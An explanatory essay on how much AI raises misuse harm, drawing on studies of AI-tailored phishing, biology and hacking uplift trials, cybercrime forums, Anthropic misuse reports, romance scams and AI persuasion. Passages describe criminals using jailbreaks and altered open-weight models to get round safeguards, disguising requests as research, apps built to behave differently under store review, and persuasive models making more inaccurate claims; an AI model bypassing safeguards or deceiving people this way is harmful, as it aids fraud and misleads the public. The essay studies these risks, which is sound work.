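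AI's cost advantage depends heavily on wages. At the global average wage of $2.25 an hour, a figure also from Heiding and colleagues, a click obtained by a human attacker costs about $1.10, less than four times what it costs with AI. Few people with a security researcher's skills work for so little, but many fraudsters live where wages are low, and they will save less by switching to AI.

In the invented town, the lower success rate makes little difference. If the AI's messages succeed 0.8% of the time instead of 2%, the attacker needs $6.25 from each victim to break even instead of $2.50. Even people in the poorest group have $10 to take, so they are still profitable to attack.

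Model prices alone also make a cost of a few cents plausible. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* that OpenAI charged $0.75 for one of its smaller models to read a million tokens, the word fragments that models process. At that price, reading five long web pages about a person, or about 20,000 tokens, costs a cent and a half. Zhang and colleagues agree that AI weakens the old trade-off between the number of attacks and their quality, but they add that targeting still often needs people to choose victims, gather context and run the campaign.

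Three cents per email is still a lot compared to ordinary spam. On the earlier estimate, tailoring would have earned the pharmacy spammers an extra $0.000028 per email, about a thousandth of what it costs with AI. Sellers of cheap pills still have no reason to tailor their emails, though they might in a little under three years if prices keep falling 13-fold a year. For now, AI tailoring suits crimes that make far more from each message, or that target a limited number of people, such as the staff of one organisation.

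### From clicks to losses

A click is only the first step of a theft. The person may then notice that the page looks wrong, or the password they type may protect nothing worth stealing. For ethical reasons, neither experiment went past the click, so neither measured how much money attackers would steal with AI-tailored emails.

Heiding and colleagues tried to bridge the gap with a model in which an email's expected revenue has three parts:

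**revenue = amount taken × chance of a click × chance that a click leads to money**

They used an industry estimate of $136 for the amount. They found no credible figure for the last part, so they used the rate from legitimate online shops, where about 2.35% of clicks lead to a sale. They also tried a low value of 0.6% and a high value of 7.9%.

With the middle value, an email from an expert and one from AI each bring in about $1.70, but the expert is assumed to spend 30 minutes per email and the AI's owner one minute. At the global average wage, the expert makes about $1 an hour more than in an ordinary job, while the AI's owner makes $98 more. At US wages and the low value, however, even fully automated phishing pays worse than an ordinary job.

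The attacker also has to build the tool first, which Heiding and colleagues estimate would take 260 hours of an engineer's time, or about $16,000. To recover that cost, the attacker would have to write to about 2,800 people with the high value, 9,900 with the middle one and 46,000 with the low one. All three numbers are small next to the millions of emails in a spam campaign, but the sixteenfold range between them comes entirely from varying a value that nobody has measured.

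Heiding and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis omits the time it takes to turn a click into money, which probably makes phishing look more profitable than it is. If this last stage still takes a person an hour per victim, cheaper emails will save the attacker much less than estimated.

### A search through 1.8 million apps

Criminals have begun to combine this kind of breadth with adaptation to each victim. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes several users of its model Claude whom the company suspects of working with ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing companies' data and demanding money not to publish it. One of them downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for passwords and digital keys that developers had left in the code by mistake. Most of the break-ins that Anthropic traced to this person relied on these or on a second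 supply of stolen keys.

The search was an older kind of scalable attack, because it used an ordinary scanning program that does not need a language model. The case resembles Carlini and colleagues' first prediction in that most of those apps could not have been worth an afternoon of an expert's time.

AI mattered more after the break-ins. Each company arranges its systems differently, so a thief normally has to work out where the valuable data is. According to Anthropic, these criminals often did not understand the systems they had entered and left the details to Claude. At one company, they went from first access to bulk theft within hours. Another suspected member of the group collected login tokens for more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work.

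Models have also become better at finding flaws. In 2025 Carlini and colleagues thought models were not yet good at finding new flaws in popular software. Anthropic's report describes a Chinese-speaking group whose automated search of network equipment turned up more than a dozen possible unknown flaws in one month. Anthropic concludes that obscurity no longer protects a system, because AI makes unusual set-ups easy to understand.

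These cases are evidence that such attacks happen, but they give little evidence of how common they are, since Anthropic chose the most notable cases it had found. They also don't show how much the same people would have stolen without Claude. ShinyHunters was already known for large thefts, and criminals were scanning the internet for weak points long before AI. The victims in the ShinyHunters cases were also organisations with large stores of data, where a single success can be worth a lot. Carlini and colleagues also predicted software that searches an ordinary person's files for something to blackmail them with. That prediction goes much further, and none of these cases shows it happening.

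## Whether AI lets more people do serious harm

Cheaper attacks let existing criminals do more. AI could also raise the number of actors, by enabling people to do serious harm who would have failed without it. That number has three parts:

**actors = people × share who want to do the harm × share of those who are able to**

Suppose 100 people in a city of a million want to do a certain kind of harm. If AI raises the share of them who are able to do it from 1% to 4%, the number who do it rises from one to four. Ability also rises among the rest of the city, but this adds no harm because they don't want to do it. Experiments can measure ability, but they provide almost no evidence of how many people want to use it for harm.

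### Testing novices

The most direct experiment gives novices a task that resembles part of a harmful project. Researchers assign them at random either to the internet alone or to the internet plus language models. Random assignment makes the two groups similar on average in talent and patience, so if their results differ by more than chance would explain, the models are the likely cause. The internet-only group provides the baseline for marginal risk. Researchers often give the result as a ratio:

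**uplift = success rate with the internet and a model ÷ success rate with the internet alone**

An uplift of 1 means the model made no difference. The ratio is unreliable when few people succeed. If two people in 100 succeed with a model and one in 100 without it, the uplift is 2, but one lucky participant could account for the difference.

Most of these trials have been in biology, where a single success could do enormous damage and few people have the skills. The early ones tested planning on paper. In 2024 the research organisation RAND had 15 teams play attackers, some with the internet alone and some with a language model as well. The difference between the two groups was well within what chance would produce (p = 0.64), according to *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which compares such trials. With only 15 teams, the trial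 could have detected only a very large effect. OpenAI also published a trial in 2024, and it too tested work on paper rather than in a laboratory.

The results of Anthropic's trials changed as its models improved. In 2024, it found no significant uplift among 30 experts. In 2025, it measured an uplift of 2.53x for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70x for the smaller Claude Sonnet 4. The Opus 4 result contributed to Anthropic's decision to release that model under stricter safeguards. But trials of this kind often had only eight to ten participants. Anthropic also ran a laboratory test with eight people and found no evidence of uplift.

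### Eight weeks in a laboratory

A much larger laboratory trial took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks' experience of the relevant laboratory work. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to attempt five tasks, which together served as a proxy for the skills needed to make a virus. Most of the researchers, at the non-profit Active Site and elsewhere, did not know who was in which group until they had fixed their method of analysis.

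The participants got a fully equipped laboratory and a list of goals, but had to find out for themselves how to do each task and which materials to ask for. Both groups could use search engines, YouTube and online textbooks. One group could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters for dangerous biology questions switched off.

| | Internet alone | Internet and models |
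|---|---|---|
| Participants | 76 | 77 |
| Completed all three core tasks | 5 (6.6%) | 4 (5.2%) |
| Completed the task of growing cells | 55.3% | 68.8% |

The main measure was completing the three core tasks, and one fewer person did so in the group with models than in the group without. More people with models succeeded at growing cells, and they did so about six days sooner on average, but the difference in success rates narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.059). The difference was significant among people who attended nearly every session.

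The trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the model group to complete the core tasks. Because so few people in either group completed them, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

In an analysis they had not planned in advance, the researchers combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. For the core tasks it gave an uplift of 1.32, with a 95% range from 0.69 to 2.35. If 66 of 1,000 novices succeeded at those tasks with the internet alone, the best estimate is that 87 would succeed with AI models, but anything from about 46 to 155 would fit the data. The trial therefore makes a tenfold increase very unlikely, but its results are consistent with either no increase or a doubling.

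The group with models also got further before failing. Hong and colleagues split four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the model group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. Someone who gets stuck late may succeed with a few more months, and a real attacker would not have to stop after eight weeks.

Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because handling cells is easier to learn by watching someone do it. The models also made mistakes that a novice would struggle to notice. In a task that required analysing DNA sequences, they often recommended the wrong materials. People who used the models more did not do better at growing cells, and two fifths of the group never uploaded a photograph to ask what was going wrong.

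These results are for models from mid-2025, which are now far behind the best, and for people with four hours of training in using them. But the trial was easier than a real attempt in some ways, because participants did not have to set up a laboratory, obtain materials or join the tasks into one project. One of the trial's two funders was the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies with an interest in reassuring results. The Forum advised on the design but did not control it, and the researchers registered their main measure before they began.

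### Answering questions on a screen

AI helps novices much more with work done entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems and allowed up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% range 2.63 to 6.87). Experts had also attempted four of the problem sets without AI, and novices with models outscored them on three.

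The comparison with experts is somewhat unfair because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. The study was also less tightly controlled than the laboratory trial. Ten participants alternated between having models and not having them, and the researchers mostly trusted participants not to use AI the rest of the time, since they had little reason to cheat. Still, these flaws probably don't fully explain an effect this large.

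The models alone often scored higher than the novices using them. Some participants must therefore have ignored correct answers or asked poor questions, so novices could gain more from the same models as they learn to use them. Safeguards did not hinder participants much, as 89.6% reported little difficulty getting sensitive information.

Together, these two trials suggest that by 2025 models had removed much of the shortage of biological knowledge but little of the shortage of practical skill. An increase in the number of people who can answer an expert's questions does not mean an equal increase in the number who can carry out an attack. The forecasters surveyed for Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* seem to have reasoned this way. They expected that if a repeat of the laboratory trial found a fivefold uplift, a human-caused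 outbreak would become only about twice as likely. Such outbreaks have very few precedents, so nobody can check this judgement against past cases.

### Advice for fraudsters

Fraud doesn't require a laboratory, so better information might let more people commit it. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested how much useful information models give about three crimes: romance scams, identity theft, and impersonating a chief executive to get an employee to send money (Mai, Gausen and colleagues, 2026, *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios*). With advice from police and policy experts, the researchers wrote series of 12 requests that followed each crime from planning to expansion, and put them to 14 models, producing 20,088 test results.

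Another language model graded each reply from 1 to 6 on whether a criminal could act on it and, separately, on whether it gave more than an ordinary web search would. A grade of 1 meant a refusal and 2 meant generic information.

| | Graded 1 or 2 | Graded 4 or higher |
|---|---|---|
| Material a criminal could use | 88.5% | 5.6% |
| Information beyond a web search | 67.5% | 7.5% |

Mai and colleagues conclude that models gave little help to criminals who did not try hard to get around the safeguards. This does not show that models know little about fraud. Two of the models were open-weight models that users had altered to stop them refusing, and 22.5% of their replies contained material that was ready to use or better. One of them, a small model from 2024, gave more usable material than much stronger models with their safeguards intact. Disguising the requests as research or training also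 raised the replies' grades by about one point out of six.

Mai and colleagues did not have participants attempt fraud, so their study measures the quality of the advice rather than anyone's success in using it. They also had no group using a search engine. Instead, experts judged what a search would turn up, which is a weaker baseline than the one in the biology trials.

A model can give poor advice about fraud and still write the cheap phishing emails described earlier. An experienced fraudster doesn't need the advice, and a model that refuses to explain a romance scam may still write an affectionate letter. In *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025) argue that even good letters would not lead many more people to commit fraud, because writing is a small part of a phishing operation and the rest still takes expertise and equipment. They wrote this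 in early 2025, when AI agents could do much less of that other work.

### Breaking into a practice network

The clearest experimental evidence that AI makes more people capable comes from hacking. In *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recruited 40 people and paired them by their experience of penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses). One person in each pair, chosen at random, got an AI agent, and the other had to work without any language model. Each person had eight hours to attack an identical practice network.

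| | Without a model | With a model |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of weaknesses found | 5.6 | 15.3 |
| Average score, weighted by severity | 26.75 | 65.95 |
| Middle participant's score | 13 | 56.5 |
| Highest score | 158 | 135 |
| Reached the internal network | 3 of 20 | 13 of 20 |

In 18 of the 20 pairs, the person with the agent found more weaknesses and got a higher score. The computing cost about 5% of what the participants were paid, or roughly $7.50 each.

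Everyone got into the outer, internet-facing part of the network. The agent more than quadrupled the number of people who got from there to the internal machines, which was the harder step. Those who did found weaknesses on about eight machines on average, with or without AI. In this test, the agent therefore mainly increased how many people could make a serious intrusion, and did little to extend how far the successful ones went.

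The participants were not novices in the sense used in the biology trials, and Yu and colleagues do not report results by skill level. The size of the effect is uncertain because each group had only 20 people and the study used a single network. The agent also ran on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a mid-sized Chinese model that the researchers chose partly because it seldom refused requests during authorised testing.

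### What criminals write on forums

If AI were turning many novices into capable criminals, some of them would probably mention it. Hughes and colleagues looked for evidence of this on underground forums, where people discuss hacking and fraud and sell tools and services. They collected 97,895 threads that mentioned AI, from the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 to 10 December 2025. They later extended the collection to 10 July 2026, bringing the total to 175,290.

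Two researchers closely analysed 3,203 threads from the first period, and one of them read more than 20,000 further discussions. Some of the threads were sampled at random, and others were selected by a language model because they discussed coding with AI. The model's selection alone would have made such discussions look far more common than they were.

Forum members were very interested in AI, but novices seemed to get little from it. In 2023 and 2024, sellers advertised chatbots for crime, such as WormGPT, that supposedly had special training in hacking and no safeguards. Many people asked for free access, but Hughes and colleagues found no significant evidence of novices using these chatbots to learn hacking or make working tools. When the apparent developers of one such product closed it, they admitted that it was just an unrestricted chatbot and that anyone could get similar results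 elsewhere.

Most members who found AI useful for coding already knew how to code. AI saved them from looking up error messages and copying examples from websites. Several warned beginners that they would not know which part of a program had failed or how to ask the model to fix it. When one member posted a guide to hiding malicious software with a model's help, another joked that such code would make a security analyst's job easy.

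Beginners also had less need for AI than outsiders might expect, because they could already buy working scripts or wait until the sellers gave them away. A new script that a model writes for a novice competes with scripts that other criminals have tested. Hughes and colleagues add that many newcomers come for the company and status of belonging to a hacking community, which a chatbot does not offer.

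### Crowded markets and the cost of getting round safeguards

Forum members used AI most for schemes that were already automated and paid very little per attempt, such as websites full of ads, fake social media accounts and some romance scams. AI made it easier to produce more of this material, but thousands of others could do the same. The website owners complained that their income was falling, partly because people now read Google's AI summaries instead of visiting websites, and they responded by publishing even more pages.

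Some romance scammers thought they were losing victims to chatbots that openly offered companionship, and that their remaining victims had grown suspicious of automated messages. A few concluded that real human conversation had become more valuable and that they should charge more for it. In a market like this, new entrants can take income from existing offenders without adding much to the total harm.

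Safeguards also hindered members, although members often got round them. From late 2024 they complained that jailbreaks, instructions that trick a model into ignoring its safeguards, were hard to find and stopped working within days or a week. Many turned to open-weight models, where a jailbreak keeps working, but found them slower and less capable. Hughes and colleagues argue that having to keep finding new jailbreaks prevents people from building a large business on them.

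Prices for fake nude images are some evidence that safeguards on ordinary image tools limit misuse. In 2023 one seller charged $1 for each fake nude image of a woman of the customer's choice. Customers would have little reason to pay if ordinary tools made such pictures on request. Hughes and colleagues suggest tracking these prices over time to measure how well safeguards work. But a dollar is unlikely to deter someone harassing one person, so safeguards may limit mass production more than individual abuse.

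In 2026, forum members began to use Claude widely for writing code, at about the same time as ordinary software companies did. Most of this work was general programming for illegal businesses rather than new hacking tools. Newcomers still complained that they could not get anything useful from AI without expertise. Others finished a project with AI but found no way to make money from it. One typical discussion of members' finances included people who took low-paid manual work to supplement their income from fraud. Jailbreaks became more elaborate, and swindlers began to sell other members fake access to Claude.

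Hughes and colleagues conclude that, by mid-2026, AI had not caused a major change in the technical side of cybercrime. Their advice to governments and companies is "don't panic", although they consider harassment with AI images more urgent.

### Anthropic's claim about attackers

Anthropic reached a very different view, based on misuse it stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. In its September 2026 report, it wrote that "sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers". It argues that AI has removed the gap in labour and tools between well-funded state groups and individuals. Its evidence comes from a hacktivist (someone who hacks for a political cause), several criminals seeking money, and a state spying operation. Each attacked many victims in a way that Anthropic says would have required many skilled people a year earlier.

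The hacktivist case is the best support for the claim. In the spring of 2026, one French speaker used Claude to attack European political parties, news media and think tanks. The hacktivist broke into at least four sites through a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, a common program for running websites, and took about 140,000 records, including people's political opinions, from a platform for managing political campaigns. The attacks went on for a month, using access to AI models stolen from paying customers.

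But it is unclear how much the hacktivist knew beforehand. This person also built a custom scanning program and directed several agents at once, which suggests some technical knowledge. The same uncertainty applies to the Chinese-speaking group that searched network equipment for unknown flaws. Two of its members were undergraduates, but they attended a school of computer engineering, and one had interned at a security company and was applying for a job in offensive hacking.

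The spying operation was sophisticated from the start, and Anthropic's evidence fits earlier public reports that link the group behind it to Russian intelligence. The group's experts saved labour by using AI to check whether security products had detected their malicious software and to rebuild it until the products no longer detected it.

These cases are good evidence that one person or a small group can now do what used to take a team, but weaker evidence that someone with no skill can. A competent programmer who could never have assembled a team can now carry out a serious intrusion, while a complete beginner may still be unable to. There are far fewer competent programmers than people with internet access, but there are still many millions.

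### Why both accounts can be right

The two accounts cover overlapping months, so newer models cannot explain most of the disagreement. The accounts describe different people, since Hughes and colleagues studied the typical low-level offender on forums that anyone can join, while Anthropic reported only its most notable cases.

Suppose AI doesn't help 9,990 of 10,000 petty offenders but lets the other ten break into large organisations. A researcher who picks 300 of the 10,000 at random has about a three in four chance of missing all ten, and will correctly report that the typical offender has gained nothing. A company that searches its records for the worst cases may find all ten and correctly report that individuals are carrying out serious attacks. Those ten could also cause most of the damage, much as a small number of users posted most of the links to false news on Twitter.

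People with a profitable method may keep it to themselves, and Hughes and colleagues could not see private groups. They reply that someone would normally start to sell such a method, or lessons in it, and they found no such market. This argument is good for petty crime, where selling tools is a common way to earn money, but weaker for spies and for gangs that make more by using a method than by selling it.

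The researchers also relied heavily on judgement when they read the threads. They had hoped a language model could identify threads in which someone used AI to overcome a barrier, but it got that label and similar ones wrong almost every time. They therefore have a strong impression that few novices succeeded, but no reliable count. They are also openly critical of AI hype, which could make them slower to accept a dramatic change.

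Anthropic can see what people ask Claude to do, which researchers who study forums cannot. But it sees only its own users and reports only those it caught. It did not publish how many similar users tried and failed, and it had no comparison group without AI. Its investigators therefore had to judge how much Claude helped, whereas the biology trials measured uplift directly.

Hughes and colleagues warn that companies have reasons to present small experiments by criminals as a major trend. When Anthropic reports that it stopped powerful attacks, it also advertises its model as powerful and itself as watchful. But it has a reason to play down misuse, since it is admitting to customers and regulators that its product helped to rob people. These mixed incentives give little reason to doubt that the individual attacks took place.

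### Whether novices or experts gain more

The answer depends partly on how one measures the gain. Suppose AI raises the share of people who can carry out a certain attack from 0.1% to 0.4% among 100,000 novices, and from 50% to 65% among 2,000 skilled people. Each group then has 300 more people who can carry out the attack, but that is a fourfold increase among novices and a 30% increase among skilled people.

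| | Able before | Able with AI | Uplift | Added actors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 novices | 100 | 400 | 4 | 300 |
| 2,000 skilled people | 1,000 | 1,300 | 1.3 | 300 |

The novices get a much larger uplift, but both groups add the same number of actors, so a trial that tests only novices would miss half of the increase. Each skilled person may also do more damage than a novice, because skilled people are more likely to choose valuable targets and avoid getting caught.

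AI helped novices a great deal with answering biology questions, but much less with hands-on work. On the forums, people who could already code seemed to gain more than beginners. Hong and colleagues suggest that experts can tell when a model is wrong and know what to ask next, which fits all three results. Their trial did not find that participants with more biology experience benefited more from the models, but it was unlikely to detect such a difference because nearly all of the participants were novices.

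In the hacking experiment, however, the median score was over four times as high among people with the agent, while the best score came from someone without it. This suggests that AI helped ordinary testers catch up with the best, rather than helping the best pull further ahead. But the top scorers in the two groups were different people, and nobody knows what the overall winner would have scored with the agent.

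Expertise matters less if the agent can find and correct its own mistakes. When Yu and colleagues also ran their agent with nobody directing it, it found 22 weaknesses and scored 76, nearly three times the average for people without AI. A novice able to start the agent could have got the same result. But the agent kept working on one outer website and never reached the internal network. One participant whose agent had stalled on the same website told it to try a different one, and got in.

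## What still limits harm once text and code are cheap

Writing the words or the code was seldom the hardest part of doing harm online, which is the best reason to think that AI changes little. Spammers depended on a few banks, password thieves depended on a limited supply of money mules, and beginners with free scripts still struggled to make a living. If the main obstacles were always other than writing text and code, they will still hold back most attempts when AI makes that writing easier.

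### The most that free production can add

Let s be the share of an operation's cost that goes on producing text and code. If AI makes that part free, the operation costs only 1 − s of what it did, so each dollar buys more by a factor of at most:

**1 ÷ (1 − s)**

If production is 30% of an operation's cost and becomes free, a $1 operation costs 70 cents, and each dollar buys about 1.4 times as much. If production is 90% of the cost, the operation costs 10 cents, and each dollar buys ten times as much. Engineers use the same arithmetic, known as Amdahl's law, to calculate how much a computer speeds up when one part of it gets faster.

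The share of the work that AI can do can grow, because agents take over steps that used to need a person. Suppose a fraud costs $100: $30 for writing, $20 for finding and researching victims, $40 for talking to them, and $10 for collecting and moving the money.

| Work that AI does for free | Share of cost (s) | Output per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | 0.3 | 1.4 times |
| Writing and research | 0.5 | 2 times |
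| Writing, research and conversations | 0.9 | 10 times |

Automating the conversations saves only $10 more than automating the writing, but it multiplies output by five instead of 1.4 because so little cost is left by then. So a small effect from chatbots that only write is a poor guide to the effect of agents that do most of the job.

AI is not quite free. If it cut the $90 of work to $9 instead of nothing, the fraud would cost $19 and output per dollar would rise about fivefold. The formula also holds only if a fraudster can buy more of the remaining steps at the old price. If only 50 people in a city will lend a thief their bank accounts, cheaper letters will not get him more accounts, and the total stolen may hardly rise. But a gang that earns more on each dollar has a reason to spend more dollars, so total harm can grow by more than the formula gives.

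### Who does the work in a romance scam

In a romance-baiting scam, a stranger spends weeks or months befriending someone online, then persuades them to put money into a fake cryptocurrency investment. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 insiders from these operations, which criminal gangs run from guarded compounds in Southeast Asia. Most were low-level scammers, and traffickers had forced many of them into the work.

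In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff found victims and kept them talking, largely from scripts. The other 13% took the victims' money, laundered it, and ran the management and the technology. If everyone cost the gang the same, having AI do the first group's work for free would multiply output per dollar by at most 7.7. If each person in the second group costs five times as much as one in the first, that limit falls to about 2.3. Forced workers earn little or nothing, although the gang has to house, feed and guard them.

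Scammers first have to reach a victim. They send texts that seem meant for someone else, or set up dating profiles with identities bought for $70–100 each. They then ask about the person's job, family and investments, and drop anyone who seems poor or suspicious. A few gangs had begun to use language models to vary the opening messages, but a model cannot supply the identities for the profiles.

AI helps more with winning trust. All 34 scam insiders interviewed from late 2024 onwards said they used ChatGPT every day, mostly to polish or translate messages or to draft replies based on the chat so far. Scammers also routinely swapped their faces on short video calls to match an invented identity. Gressel and colleagues heard of no gang that left a whole relationship to an AI agent, and insiders said trafficked workers were still cheaper than paying for a model. Model prices have fallen a lot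 since then, so this may no longer be true.

In one experiment, 22 volunteers chatted on WhatsApp for a week with two partners. They believed both were people, but one was an AI agent that made small typing errors, waited before replying and went offline at night. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The agent persuaded 46% of the volunteers, and the human partners persuaded 18%. Volunteers also reported trusting the agent more, and one described it as "a very good listener".

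The trial was tiny, and the human partners were university staff with six hours' training, whereas real scammers have months of practice and face violence if they miss their quotas. The two partners also recommended different apps. Installing a free app is a much smaller step than handing over savings. Still, the trial makes it plausible that an agent can do most of what the 87% do.

People still handle the last step, taking the money. Once a victim trusts the scammer, senior staff take over. They show the victim false profits, allow a small withdrawal to build confidence, press for larger sums and then invent fees when the victim tries to leave. Insiders said this stage was too important to hand to software, because one mistake could waste weeks of work.

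The scammers' tools were already cheap. One worker had heard that a copy of an investment website cost a little over $200. Cryptocurrency had also eased the shortage of money mules, because no bank can reverse the transfers. Gressel and colleagues cite estimates that more than $75 billion in stolen cryptocurrency passed through scam-linked accounts in four years. The gangs had therefore solved much of the payment problem without AI. They may next run short of people who are good at the final persuasion. If agents delivered seven times as many trusting victims, a gang would need about seven times as many of these specialists, or software to replace them.

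### Charging for the conversation

A Chinese app studio avoided the final stage, talking someone into an investment, by charging users for the conversation itself. According to Anthropic, the studio used Claude to build more than 20 dating apps and to play most of the people on them, while advertising the service as fully human. Users bought coins to keep sending messages.

Over two weeks in April 2026, the studio used Claude to write about 2.36 million messages in chats between more than 4,700 invented personas and at least 25,000 real people. Writing that many by hand would have taken about 350 people, each sending a message a minute for eight hours every day.

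The studio still recruited real people, about one for every three AI characters, to make the apps seem genuine by making live video calls and following users back on social media. Another company's model suggested replies for these recruits to tap. The studio also depended on Apple and Google, and built the apps to behave differently while the two companies reviewed them. Someone who spends too much on coins probably loses far less than the victim of an investment scam, so this kind of automation may add many victims without adding as much to total losses.

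People also often control the most valuable decisions in hacking. In the cases Anthropic investigated, people still chose the targets, reviewed the results and worked out how to profit from them. Anthropic concludes that AI lowers the cost of an attack but leaves the amount attackers can make from it about the same.

### Whether more false news finds more readers

Political deception needs an audience. In 2023, Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued that fears about AI and misinformation were overblown, mainly because demand limits how much false news people read. There was already far more of it than anyone could read, and most people paid it little attention. The Twitter studies described earlier fit this view, since exposure to fake news sites was concentrated in a small share of accounts.

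Suppose 1,000 people each see 100 posts a day, and 1% of the posts they see are false stories. Those stories get 1,000 views a day in total. If there are ten stories, each gets 100 views on average. If AI raises the number of stories to 1,000 and the share stays at 1%, each gets one view on average, and people read no more false news than before.

According to the summary in the Oxford Internet Institute's *Fears about the impact of generative AI on misinformation are overblown*, more polished fakes may not help people who spread misinformation, because they often want it to look authentic or be easy to follow. The summary adds that AI does little to improve the systems that deliver messages to chosen groups, and that even a message written for one person has little effect if that person ignores it.

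Simon and Altay returned to the question after the many elections of 2024. In *Don't Panic (Yet)* (2025), they conclude that the large effects many people had predicted did not happen, and that traditional sources of influence mattered more. In a shorter essay, *Generative AI and elections*, they advise readers to worry more about humans than about AI systems.

The 2024 elections are good evidence against a large effect from AI, but not against a small one. Polls can rarely distinguish a one-point shift caused by AI from one with other causes, and one point can decide a close election. The models of 2024 were also much weaker than today's. And demand may depend partly on supply, because someone who can produce 1,000 versions of a story and promote the most popular may find one that interests people who ignored the first ten.

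More recent evidence still suggests that attention is the main limit. Anthropic found that most of the content from the influence operations it uncovered in 2025 and 2026 drew little or no genuine engagement. A French advertising agency used Claude to fill about 70 fake news websites with at least 8,913 articles in around 20 languages. The agency promoted them through more than 250 fake accounts, but most of the articles had hardly any readers.

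The operations with the widest genuine reach already had an audience. In the Central African Republic, a Russian-speaking operative used Claude to prepare material for a radio station that broadcast it daily. Russian state media employees similarly used Claude as an extra editor for established channels. These cases suggest that AI is more useful to propagandists who already have listeners than to those who need to find them. However, they do not show how well a finished campaign might do, because Anthropic stopped several before they could build an audience.

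### What a conversation can change

Once people do pay attention, AI can be very persuasive. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK, covering 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with a model instructed to persuade them, and then rated it again. The researchers compared the results with those of people who had no persuasive conversation.

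A typical conversation lasted nine minutes and moved opinions by about 9 points. A conversation with GPT-4o moved people by about 10 points, while reading a 200-word argument from it moved them by about 7. After a month, 36–42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

Tailoring arguments by giving the model information about the person added only 0.43 points on average, while telling it to provide facts and evidence added 2.3. Personal details help a fraudster make an email look relevant, but they seem to help much less with a political argument. Special training raised the effect of a small open-weight model from about 6 points to 9, roughly the same as a much larger commercial model, so a persuader does not need the most powerful model.

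Models made less accurate claims when they were most persuasive. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people by 15.9 points, and that about 30% of its factual claims would be inaccurate, compared with an average of 16% across all conditions. The inaccuracy did not seem to cause the extra persuasion, because telling a model to make things up did not make it more convincing.

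Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues later compared AI with skilled people in a set of experiments (*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, 2026). They recruited members of the public, the winners of a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers, and debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. Several groups could win prizes of up to £1,000.

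| Persuader | Average shift in opinion (points) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

AI also raised more money for charity than canvassers did. People who had just received a £1 bonus gave about 21 pence more of it to Save the Children after talking to Claude than after a neutral chat, and 7 pence more after talking to a canvasser.

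The models' advantage came from speed. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words, while the models produced 294 words almost at once and made about 37 factual claims per conversation. When the researchers limited a model to human speed and length, it made about 12 claims and did no better than the coached debaters. Writing is seldom the bottleneck, but in a live argument a person's typing speed limits how much evidence they can present.

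Reaching people and holding their interest are still difficult. The participants were paid volunteers, and the conversations in the first study typically took 14 minutes. If 1% of a million voters agreed to such a conversation, a 13-point shift among those 10,000 people would raise average support across the million by only 0.13 points. The AI's effect also fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 when the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Hackenburg and colleagues note that exposure may matter more than persuasiveness for influencing large numbers of people.

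### The price of a persuaded voter

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) estimates the cost of this difficulty. It treats persuasion as two steps, in which a voter receives a message and then accepts it. Most experiments skip the first step by paying people to take part.

In two experiments with more than 10,000 people, chatbots persuaded about as well as videos of human advocates, including real campaign advertisements. Chen and colleagues then added the cost of getting voters' attention and estimated that a chatbot campaign would spend $48–74 per voter persuaded, compared with $100 for a traditional campaign. Each dollar would therefore persuade about 1.4 to 2.1 times as many voters, roughly the gain the ceiling formula gives if AI removes between a quarter and a half of the cost. Traditional campaigning was also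 much easier to expand, because a campaign can buy more television time but cannot easily get millions of people to talk to its chatbot.

These estimates are based on models from 2024 and early 2025. The 2026 experiments suggest that newer models, told to argue with facts, would persuade more of the voters they reach. If a chatbot became twice as persuasive, the cost per persuaded voter would halve, to $24–37, but voters would be no more willing to start a conversation with it. That may change as more of them ask chatbots their own questions about politics.

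### Accounts that imitate a crowd

Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, warn of groups of AI agents that run many accounts, work together and adapt to the people around them. Such accounts could make an unpopular opinion look widely shared, and that appearance can influence people who never read a false story. This challenges the argument from limited demand, because the accounts add apparent supporters rather than more things to read.

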